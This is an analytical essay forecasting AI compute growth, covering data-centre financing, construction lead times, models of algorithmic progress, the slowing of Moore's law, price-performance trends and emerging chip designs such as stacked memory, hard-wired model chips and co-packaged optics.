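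Investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the AI boom. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's forecast for the year's AI capital spending rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Spending at the five largest cloud companies was growing about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow grew about 23%. By the second quarter, spending exceeded cash flow, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026). The companies remain very profitable, but they now need outside money to keep expanding at this rate. Alphabet, for example, raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder.

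If that outside money stopped, spending could grow only as fast as cash flow. With chips improving about 1.5× a year, new computing capacity would then grow about 1.8× a year instead of 2.5×.

### Why each expansion takes longer

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute would grow more slowly even if investors remained willing to pay for more of it. It reasoned that nobody knows what a thousand times more compute would earn, and that a mistake at that scale would be ruinous. The second phase of the first Colossus data centre alone needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to fund perhaps a tenfold expansion and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next one.

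How long they wait depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a project to releasing the model it produces. Larger projects run into slower kinds of construction:

| What a laboratory needs | Investment | Lead time | Reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none | Cloud companies can supply up to a few thousand chips within days |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months | Negotiation and delivery; Meta waited 6 months for 10,000 chips |
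| A data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years | Hundreds of thousands of chips usually need a new building |
| A very large data centre and a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | Over a million chips can need more than a gigawatt |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years | The machines take 12–18 months to arrive |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years | About 3 years of building, plus permits and preparation |

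Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. At that pace, it would reach a trillion-dollar cluster by about 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

Compute growth can slow even if investors approve the same multiple in every round of investment, because larger rounds take longer. Suppose a company multiplies its compute by 2.2 in each round, and a round takes one year at $15 billion plus another year for each tenfold increase in spending. At $150 billion a round takes two years, so compute grows about 1.5× a year. At $1 trillion it grows about 1.3× a year.

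The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch AI allowed that a tenfold increase might add only four months, which in the same calculation moves the trillion-dollar cluster to about 2032. Investors might also learn to predict returns from benchmarks instead of waiting for products. Some builders are much faster than the table suggests. xAI, for example, finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government that treated AI as a wartime project could shorten the wait further.

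The slowdown has not affected the laboratories so far. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, and at least one large project, Meta's Hyperion, is now expected sooner. The 2025 article expected it in late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than the current estimate, although the 2025 estimate was based on power and the current one is based on computing capacity.

Laboratories avoided some of the wait by renting what others had already built. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Such deals become harder to find as the leading laboratories take up the spare capacity, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026. Lead times will therefore probably matter more around 2030 than they have so far.

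Forecasts of when growth will slow differ less than their titles suggest. *Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that rate, repeating the scaling of the six years after ChatGPT would take 20 to 25 years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that growth in compute, investment and energy can probably continue until 2030, but might end sooner if investor sentiment changes, regulation is tight, or chips or energy run short. On either account, a forecast for 2035 would cover several years of much slower growth, unless AI itself changes the economy.

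### Borrowing against future revenue

Lenders have been more willing to lend in advance than the lead-time argument assumes. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) found nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan.

Most of the financing pays for Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the chips if the payments stop. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. The largest guaranteed portion carries 5.75% interest, and the $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion finances five data centres, with Google guaranteeing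 part of the rent.

Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. This is good evidence for the next two or three years but weaker evidence for the 2030s, because the guarantors sell to the laboratories they guarantee. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic's income, the value of the chips and Broadcom's sales would all fall too.

How long such borrowing can continue depends on revenue. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion to build one gigawatt, reaching 12 gigawatts would cost about $380 billion, more than nine times OpenAI's current yearly revenue. Other companies will pay much of this up front, but OpenAI has to repay them through rent.

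Revenue has so far grown fast enough to make these sums plausible. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Revenue pays for the compute that makes better models, and better models bring in more revenue. But if the two companies' revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. By the early 2030s, then, either growth will have slowed or AI will have transformed the economy. A long-term forecast has to allow for both outcomes, which imply very different amounts of compute in 2040.

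### When better methods also need compute

Better algorithms could in principle take over when spending slows, but only if researchers can find them without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume they cannot, and their model shows how much this matters. As the first section described, they make the time horizon H a power of effective training compute, H = k(A × C)ᵞ. For algorithmic efficiency A, they use a version of the research equation in Davidson's takeoff model:

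growth rate of A = c × Eᵃ / Aᵇ

Here E is the compute that a laboratory uses for experiments, which takes the place of research effort. For A to grow at a steady rate, Aᵇ has to rise exactly as fast as Eᵃ. Its growth rate therefore settles at a/b times the growth rate of E, and with compute growing as fast as it does now, this takes only months. If a laboratory also divides its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, then

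growth rate of H = γ × (1 + a/b) × growth rate of research compute

where research compute means C and E together. The three researchers put γ at about 0.45 and a/b at about 0.95, so each doubling of research compute makes the time horizon about 1.85 times as long. Slower spending reduces progress twice, once through smaller training runs and again through fewer experiments.

The model predicts that if the algorithms stay the same, the horizon plotted against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, will form a straight line. The researchers tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes built with nearly the same methods. They measured the Llama models' horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. One shared slope explained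 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

The lines flattened somewhat at the top. One reason may be that Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. Correcting for this with the 2022 scaling law raised the share explained to 95%. The researchers call the evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it covers only two model families and some flattening remained.

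For the forecast, they took OpenAI's own projections, in which compute keeps growing roughly as before until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate continues after 2030, and that chips keep improving as they did from 2018 to 2025, an assumption the next section examines. Delays grow with the difficulty of the milestone, because harder milestones fall further into the slow period:

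| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| Week-long tasks, 50% success | About 2 years |
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | About 4 years |
| Month-long tasks, 80% success | About 7 years |
| Week-long tasks, 50% success, if the flattening is real | About 7 years |

The last row comes from a version of the model in which each increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before. A slight bend in a line fitted to two families of models adds five years to the delay, so the forecast is much more fragile than the good fit suggests.

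Progress since November 2025 also fits the model poorly. In OpenAI's data from 2018 to 2025, research compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, a little over 3× a year. METR now finds that the horizon grows about tenfold a year, so according to the model, research compute should be growing roughly tenfold too. Epoch AI estimates that spending grows 3× to 4× a year, which, combined with improvements in chips, implies that compute grows only 4.5× to 6×. Reinforcement learning may have made each unit of compute more effective, in which case γ is not constant. Or something besides compute may be speeding up research, as METR concluded when it examined Anthropic.

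### If AI can do the research

The model assumes that compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress, so no number of researchers, human or artificial, can make up for a shortage of it. That assumption rules out a software-only singularity, a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI systems improve their own algorithms without needing more chips. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable and say their forecasts hold only until such an acceleration begins.

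They also added human researchers to the equation, with a weight of 0.67 against 0.33 for experimental compute. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6× a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, the horizon's growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%, so continued hiring would make little difference.

AI systems doing research would change it much more, because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Suppose they did all the research, and their number grew in proportion to both compute and algorithmic efficiency. With the same weights, a 1% gain in efficiency would produce 1% more researchers, who would add a further 0.64% (0.95 × 0.67) to efficiency, and so on in ever smaller steps. Efficiency would then grow about 2.75 times as fast as without this feedback, and the time horizon nearly twice as fast. Progress would still gradually fade if compute stopped growing.

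A software-only acceleration requires each 1% gain to produce more than another 1%. This could happen if AI researchers became more skilled as well as more numerous, because the calculation above counts only their numbers. It is less likely if thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, because additional researchers would then have to wait for the same chips. The acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, so the question is far from settled.

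If the acceleration is possible, its timing depends largely on whether AI can take over research before spending slows. If AI reaches that point first, perhaps before 2028, the delays in the table would mostly disappear, and the model's date of 2033 for month-long tasks would be too late. If spending slows first, AI would approach that point more slowly, and the acceleration could arrive many years later than current trends suggest. A forecast that allows for both possibilities should therefore put substantial probability on the next few years and on the late 2030s or beyond, with less in between.

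## What the slowing of Moore's law takes away

Once AI budgets stop growing, the computing power bought each year can grow only if chips improve. Moore's law is a name for four trends that slowed at different times, and price-performance, the trend used in AI forecasts, has slowed least. Many people nonetheless expect chips to stop improving because Moore's law is slowing.

### Four trends under one name

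In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. Ten years later he revised the rate to every two years. His observation covered both how many transistors fit on a chip and what each one costs.

Density is still rising, but slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, plans to start production on its A14 process in 2028, about three years after its predecessor, N2. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that a typical chip will be 1.2 times as dense on A14 as on N2. At that pace, density doubles about every eleven years. A13, which TSMC (2026) has scheduled for 2029, reduces chip area by only another 6%.

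Transistor counts per product have stayed closer to Moore's pace. Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, has 336 billion transistors, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors*. That is 62% more than its predecessor Blackwell, which went on sale about two years earlier. Both chips reach these counts by joining two large pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package.

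Cost per transistor stopped falling long ago. A 2023 essay in *Asterisk* magazine dates the halt to 2011, when the 28-nanometre process arrived, and shows the cost rising since then, but Google's Milind Shah, as quoted by Or-Bach, says it has stayed flat. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 to make on TSMC's N5 process and will cost about $11 on A16, which reaches volume production in 2027. Bajarin is more confident of the direction than of the exact figures, with good reason, because press reports disagree even on the price of a 2-nanometre wafer, the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives a price of about $30,000, while PhoneArena's *Great news for phone buyers* gives $22,000 to $24,000.

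A doubling in cost per transistor matters less for AI chips than for most products, because memory, packaging and profit make up most of an AI chip's price. At Bajarin's cost per transistor for N5, the transistors in Nvidia's Rubin chip would cost about $1,800 to make, and at the A16 cost about $3,700. Nvidia charged roughly $26,000 in 2025 for the H100, a much smaller chip.

Power per transistor was the first of the four trends to break. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

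P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it has to move), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed what happens when engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage by the same factor κ. C and V each fall by κ, and the transistor can switch κ times faster, so P falls by κ². The transistor also takes up κ² less area. A chip of fixed size therefore uses the same power however many transistors engineers fit on it, and it runs faster too.

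Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s because, at lower voltages, too much current leaked through transistors that were switched off. Clock speeds then stalled (Coyle and Hampton, 2023, *Twenty-first century progress in computing*), and chipmakers added more processing cores instead of making them faster. Under Dennard scaling, halving a transistor's area would have cut its power at a given speed by 65%. Moving a design from N2 to A14 will cut it by 25% to 30%, which is still a larger gain than the one in density. A data centre with a fixed supply of electricity could get 33% to 43% more calculation from chips made on the newer process, if the rest of the system improved equally.

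### Why measurements of price-performance differ

In 2022 Epoch AI measured the price-performance of 470 graphics chips (GPUs) that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. Coyle and Hampton fitted the same data with a trend line whose slope changes in 2015, and did a similar calculation for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. More recently, Epoch AI estimated the price-performance of AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025.

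| Chips | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs | 2006–2021 | 1.33× | 2.5 years |
| The same GPUs, after the change of slope | from 2015 | 1.21× | 3.7 years |
| CPUs | 2000–2005 | 1.57× | 1.5 years |
| CPUs | 2015–2022 | 1.03× | about 21 years |
| AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.49× | 1.7 years |

In the table, GPU progress appears to slow after 2015 and then more than recover, but much of this pattern comes from differences in what the studies measured. The 470-GPU study measured arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, the standard format for graphics. AI developers mostly use shorter numbers, which are less precise but much faster to multiply, on specialised circuits called tensor cores. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates that 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores is roughly ten times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A researcher on the 470-GPU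 study later wrote, in a note on *Trends in GPU price performance*, that 32-bit speed was "just not the right thing to look at" and that the team should have said so more clearly.

The newer analysis multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones scores the same in both formats. The 49% a year therefore excludes any gain from shorter numbers. A developer who also moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training over three years would have gained nearly 1.9× a year in total.

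The two Epoch AI studies also weight the chips differently. The older one gives each chip model equal weight, including many that no AI laboratory would buy, while the newer one weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Among the 26 GPUs in the older study that researchers had used for machine learning, price-performance doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that part of this faster rate came from laboratories moving to better chips. A shift in what people buy can raise the newer figure in the same way, even if no chip improves.

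The 49% annual growth estimate has a 90% interval of 36% to 66% and is based on only twelve quarters of data. Price-performance grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, but a longer comparison supports the 49% estimate. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, which also works out to 49% a year.

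The history of CPUs is a reason for caution about extending that line. CPUs once improved faster than AI chips do now, but almost stopped improving within fifteen years. Coyle and Hampton found that the cost of CPU calculation rose after 2015 on one of their four benchmarks. Computing as a whole kept getting cheaper because users with suitable work moved it to GPUs.

### Where the gains came from and which can run out

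Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has described GPU progress as a 25-fold gain every five years, or a doubling about every 13 months. Epoch AI found this strongly overstated for the 470 GPUs. Nvidia can nevertheless show even faster growth by counting operations in whatever number format is fastest on each chip. NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) gives a 1,000-fold gain in ten years, and later Nvidia slides on the website of the National Academies extend this to 5,000-fold in twelve. Both presentations divide the gain into factors:

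| Source of the gain | Up to the H100 | Up to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Better manufacturing processes | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2× | 2× |
| More silicon per chip | none | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Better manufacturing accounts for about 13% of either total on a logarithmic scale. This probably understates its importance, since designers need many transistors to build the specialised circuits behind the other gains. Even so, the small share explains how AI chips could improve so quickly while transistors improved slowly. Blackwell is five times as fast as the H100, for example. Shorter numbers and extra silicon each contributed a factor of two to that increase, and better manufacturing contributed a factor of 1.2.

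Gains from using shorter numbers will run out soonest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*, Rubin does 130 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, 17.5 quadrillion on 8-bit numbers and 35 quadrillion on 4-bit numbers in training. Only two more halvings are possible, from 4 bits to 2 and then to 1. If each doubled the speed, together they would make chips four times faster, equal to about three and a half years of progress at 49% a year. Developers may not get that much, because rounding errors grow as numbers shorten and can spoil training.

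Packages have much more room to grow. TSMC's largest packages now cover 5.5 reticles, where a reticle is the area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once. TSMC plans 14-reticle packages for 2028, each holding about ten large computing dies, and a wafer-sized system of 40 reticles for 2029. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, due in late 2027, will have four reticle-sized dies, according to Lockwood. Larger packages move data between dies faster and with less energy, which helps when thousands of chips work together. But a package with twice as much silicon costs more to make, so larger size alone does little to improve price-performance.

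Lower seller margins could provide another one-off gain. Bajarin expects gross margins on GPUs to stay in the mid-70s, meaning about three-quarters of the price is left after production costs. A fall to 50% would halve the price, and selling at cost would cut it to a quarter. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. Much of that gap arises because Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google pays its suppliers and the GB300 at what customers pay Nvidia.

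Google and its partner Broadcom have begun selling TPUs to outside customers, so competition may eventually push Nvidia's prices down. Forecasters could easily mistake such a one-time price cut for faster technical progress. High margins can also hide a slowdown, because a seller as profitable as Nvidia can absorb higher manufacturing costs for several generations without raising the price per calculation.

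Better manufacturing and better chip design would remain as sources of improvement. If cost per transistor keeps rising, new manufacturing processes will mainly save electricity, and the purchase price of a given amount of calculation could stop falling unless designers get more work from each transistor. They have done so repeatedly since Dennard scaling ended, but the factor Nvidia attributes to more powerful instructions did not change between the H100 and Blackwell.

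### A forecast of when GPUs would stop improving

In Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, published in 2022, researchers tried to calculate when physical limits would stop progress. They fitted a formula to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021:

log₁₀(speed) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size)

The formula relates a chip's speed, measured in 32-bit operations per second without tensor cores, to its number of cores and its process size, the manufacturing generation in nanometres. It accounts for 95% of the variation in the data. Doubling the cores makes a chip about 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size makes it about 1.3 times as fast. Historically, cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years.

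The researchers then extended both trends until each reached a limit. They set the minimum possible process size at 0.7 nanometres, not much wider than a silicon atom, but considered any limit up to about 3 nanometres plausible. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by giving each one fewer transistors. The lowest figure for any GPU in the data was 600,000 transistors per core, and the researchers used this and the higher figures for machine-learning chips to estimate how far designers could reduce the number.

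In 1,000 simulations with different limits and growth rates, the median date was 2030 for the end of transistor shrinking and 2033 for the end of adding cores. Simulated performance levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. The simulations did not include three-dimensional chip designs or any replacement for the silicon transistor.

The forecast looks reasonable so far by its own measure. According to Epoch AI, AMD's MI325X reached 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2024, already inside the predicted final range, and Rubin reaches 1.3 × 10¹⁴. The top of that range is at most about six times the MI325X's speed. Nvidia's 32-bit speed per die has not increased recently. The H200 of 2024 does 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second on one die, and Rubin does about 6.5 × 10¹³ on each of its two.

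None of this slowed AI, because AI developers were using other number formats. Rubin's speed on 4-bit numbers is 35 times the forecast's upper limit. The flat 32-bit figures are also weak evidence of a physical barrier. Designers may instead have used the available space for tensor cores, much as they neglected 64-bit arithmetic once customers stopped needing it.

A second problem is that process size is partly a marketing term. Epoch AI's researchers noted this and found that it had closely followed the smallest real dimension of transistors, but that may not continue. TSMC's A13 is nominally a 1.3-nanometre process, yet its lines are only about 3% narrower than those of A14. If nominal sizes keep shrinking this way, they could fall below 0.7 nanometres while the transistors remain far larger, and a forecast based on nominal sizes would give the wrong date.

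The forecast is more useful as an estimate of when one source of improvement will weaken. In its 2022 roadmap, the semiconductor industry expected the shrinking of basic dimensions to slow and level off around 2028. TSMC plans small but continuing gains in 2028 and 2029 without High-NA lithography, an expensive new generation of chip-printing machines. So the company still has at least one untried tool for the 2030s.

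### Earlier announcements of the end

People who declare Moore's law over have usually been right about one of the four trends but wrong about what would follow. In 2014 Or-Bach, who had an interest in the matter because his company develops three-dimensional chips, said that transistor costs had stopped falling at 28 nanometres. Shah's data supported the claim in 2023, and TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years* reported it as the death of Moore's law. Over those years, AI grew from a research field into the main source of demand for advanced chips.

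The Asterisk essay warned in 2023 about a different bottleneck, how fast chips can fetch data from memory. Over the previous two decades, memory bandwidth had grown 30-fold and peak processor speed 90,000-fold. If those trends continued and developers would not let the time spent moving data more than double, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. In that scenario, GPT-5 would arrive in 2040, but OpenAI released it in August 2025.

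The essay presented this as one possibility and listed ways around it, such as stacked memory and algorithms that fetch data less often. Chipmakers used stacked memory, and Rubin reads its memory at 22 terabytes a second, about eleven times as fast as the A100 of 2020. The author's arithmetic was sound, but the assumption that bandwidth would keep to its old trend was wrong, because that trend came from a time when few customers would pay for more bandwidth.

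Predictions that manufacturing gains would end have also come too early. TechInsights' *TSMC 2025 Technology Symposium* (2025) notes that many people had expected these gains to disappear, but TSMC promised essentially the same gains for A14 as for N2. The gains per generation are small by the standards of the 1990s, but for now they have stopped getting smaller.

This record is a reason to discount any particular end date, but keeping the trend going has taken more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimated the effective number of researchers behind Moore's law by dividing the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers. This number rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, while transistor counts kept doubling every two years, so research productivity, meaning growth per researcher,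 fell by 6.8% a year. Other ways of counting relevant research across the industry gave declines in productivity of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objected that this should surprise nobody. By its count, chips had become 32 million times as dense since 1970, so each doubling now adds far more than a doubling did then. The objection is a fair criticism of economists who assume that a constant number of researchers produces constant exponential growth. It makes no difference to forecasters, because the trend still needed an ever larger research effort.

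Bloom and colleagues found that transistor counts grew 35% a year while research effort rose 6.8% a year. These figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if research effort stopped growing. If growth is proportional to effort, the research equation in Davidson's model fits these rates when b, the exponent that makes ideas harder to find, is about 0.19. With constant effort, growth in transistor counts would fall to about 21% a year after a decade, and density would rise 14-fold over that decade instead of 32-fold. If price-performance behaved similarly, it would improve about 21-fold in ten years instead of 54-fold.

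That case is realistic because AI now pays for much of chip research. According to Tom's Hardware, AI and other high-performance chips have overtaken smartphones as a source of revenue for TSMC. If AI spending levelled off, chip research budgets probably would too, and price-performance would improve more slowly a few years later, because research takes that long to reach the market.

### What a forecast loses without better chips

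The effect of chip progress on a forecast depends on what else is growing. With Epoch AI's rates of 3.5× a year for spending and 1.49× for price-performance, and DeepMind's 3× for algorithms, effective compute grows

3.5 × 1.49 × 3 ≈ 15.6× a year

If price-performance stopped improving tomorrow, growth would fall from 15.6× to 3.5 × 3 = 10.5× a year. On a logarithmic scale, this removes about 15% of the growth, since ln 1.49 / ln 15.6 ≈ 0.15. The next table repeats the calculation with flat spending and with different assumptions about algorithms.

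| Spending | Algorithms | Growth with better chips | Growth without | Share of growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5× a year | 3× a year | 15.6× | 10.5× | 15% |
| Flat | 3× a year | 4.5× | 3× | 27% |
| Flat | 1.6× a year | 2.4× | 1.6× | 46% |
| Flat | Depend on growing compute | 2.2× | 1× | 100% |

The third row uses Gundlach's low estimate of algorithmic progress. The last row uses the assumption of Whitfill and colleagues that algorithms improve only as fast as compute for experiments allows, with their ratio of 0.95 between the two growth rates. Under this assumption, once spending is flat, only better chips make compute grow, so all lasting progress in algorithms depends on them too. Without better chips, improvement would fade out over some years. How much Moore's law matters to a long forecast therefore depends heavily on an unsettled question about algorithms.

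The slowing of Moore's law has little effect on a two-year forecast under almost any assumption. If spending keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at their current rates, a complete halt in price-performance gains would delay the effective compute expected in two years by about four months. Such a halt is also very unlikely within two years, because Nvidia has already designed the chips that laboratories will buy in 2027 and TSMC has scheduled its processes through 2029.

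At 49% annual growth, the computation a dollar buys increases 54-fold over ten years. The ends of Epoch AI's interval for that growth rate give 22-fold and about 160-fold, so even the measured trend is uncertain by a factor of seven. If AI chips slowed to the rate Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs after 2015, the increase would be about 6.5-fold. At the CPU rate, it would be 1.4-fold. With flat spending and algorithms still improving 3× a year, the combined hardware and algorithmic gain that the 49% trend would reach in ten years would arrive about one and a half years late at the GPU rate and three years late at the CPU rate.

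Spending growth will probably slow around 2030, and Epoch AI's GPU model predicts that transistors will stop shrinking at about the same time. The gains from shorter number formats may also have run out by then. These slowdowns hardly affect forecasts for 2028, but a forecast for 2040 covers about ten years in which chip progress would account for a larger share of compute growth, while the most dependable sources of that progress may be weakening.

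## What could follow the shrinking transistor

When transistors stop shrinking, engineers can still arrange them better. Most proposals for later chips shorten the distance between memory and the circuits that do arithmetic, because fetching a number now takes far more time and energy than calculating with it. Engineers call this the memory wall.

### The memory wall

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that one 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading one bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80, more than 500 times as much as the operation itself. *Energy Efficient Software Hardware CoDesign for Machine Learning* (2026) gives a ratio of about 200. The ratio depends on the chip, but by either estimate moving data uses far more energy than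 the arithmetic.

The gap between computing speed and memory bandwidth has also widened. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), Nvidia's chips became 80 times as fast at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold. AI rarely uses 64-bit numbers, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

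A model with 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 100 gigabytes. If it uses every parameter for each token it writes, Nvidia's Rubin chip, which reads 22 terabytes a second, can read the whole model 220 times a second and write 220 tokens for one user. The chip's arithmetic circuits could produce about 87,500 tokens in that second, so they would sit idle more than 99% of the time. Companies reduce the waste by serving many users at once, because the chip can then read the parameters once for all of them. But it also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

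The memory wall mainly slows models that are writing text. It slows pretraining much less, because the chip processes many tokens in parallel and arithmetic is usually the limit. Reasoning and reinforcement learning both require models to write a lot of text, so the problem has grown as developers moved beyond pretraining. The price-performance figures in the previous section count only arithmetic, so they overstate the gains for this kind of work. Ma and Patterson also found that the price of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked kind that AI chips use, rose 35% per gigabyte from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary memory became much cheaper.

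### Stacked chips

HBM sits beside the processor. The next step is to put memory directly on top of the processor and join the two with copper contacts a few thousandths of a millimetre apart. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) reports that this cuts the energy needed to read a bit to 0.66–0.88 picojoules, 77% to 83% less than HBM. A chip could then read four to six times as much data for the same energy.

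A more ambitious method builds memory and logic in layers on a single piece of silicon. Engineers from four American universities made such a chip in a commercial factory, and Carnegie Mellon University (2025) reports four times the bandwidth and computing throughput of a flat design with the same area. Penn Engineering's *Scientists and U.S. Foundry Achieve 3D Chip Breakthrough to Accelerate AI* (2025) adds that simulated versions with more layers perform up to 12 times as well, and that the researchers see a path to a 100- to 1,000-fold improvement in energy use multiplied by delay. Only the fourfold gain was measured on hardware. The factory used a 90/130-nanometre process, many generations behind TSMC's, so the test does not show how the method would perform against a leading chip.

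The main obstacle to stacking is heat, since a stack has less surface to cool than the same circuits laid flat. Hot memory also loses its data sooner and needs refreshing more often, which produces more heat. Designers can reduce the heat by running the logic more slowly, and Ma and Patterson think this is acceptable when a model is generating text because the arithmetic circuits are mostly idle. They also recommend stacking flash memory, the kind in phones, which could hold about ten times as much as HBM. Flash wears out when a chip writes to it often, but it could store a finished model's parameters, which don't change.

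### Chips built for one model

The startup Taalas avoids fetching parameters by building them into the chip. Its HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024. In *AI inference cast in silicon*, heise online got almost 16,000 tokens a second from the company's public chatbot, compared with about 230 for Nvidia's H200 on the same model. Taalas claims the chip uses a tenth of the power of ordinary GPUs.

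The speed ratio of about 70 compares the speeds a single user gets. A GPU serves many people at once, and *Exstill* (2026) points out that Taalas has not said how many the HC1 can serve, so nobody outside the company can work out its energy per token. The HC1 also stores parameters in only 3 or 6 bits, which reduces quality somewhat.

Model size is a harder problem. The HC1 holds 8 billion parameters and is almost as large as a single die can be, so at that density a model with a trillion parameters would need about 125 such dies. Groq and Cerebras tried to keep whole models in fast on-chip memory a decade ago, and both had to add external memory when language models became too large for it.

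A hard-wired chip also becomes obsolete with its model. Taalas expects to turn a new model into a chip in about two months, which is fast for the chip industry but slow compared with how often laboratories replace their models. Hard-wiring can help with training only by freeing other chips, because training constantly changes the parameters. AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas and plans to use its technology alongside GPUs, according to Outlook Business' *AMD To Acquire Chip Startup Taalas To Boost AI Inference Capabilities*. Larger claims come from designs that nobody has manufactured. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) projects an energy-efficiency gain of 1,047 times over the H100 for one such design.

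### Optical links

Large training runs spread a model over thousands of chips, which have to exchange data continually. Optical fibres already carry much of this traffic, but the signals first travel through several inches of copper to a plug-in module that converts them to light. Co-packaged optics puts the converter next to the switch chip, which shortens the copper path to millimetres.

The cloud company Lambda has installed such switches in a cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in Quebec. Rojas (2026), in *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*, reports that delays fell by 3.8% within a rack and 10.1% across a larger group of machines, with no change in throughput. Lambda says each switch uses 3.95 kilowatts instead of 7. In a cluster of 10,368 GPUs, the saving would power about 470 more GPUs, an increase of 4.5%. This helps a company short of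 electricity, but it is small compared with even one year of ordinary chip progress.

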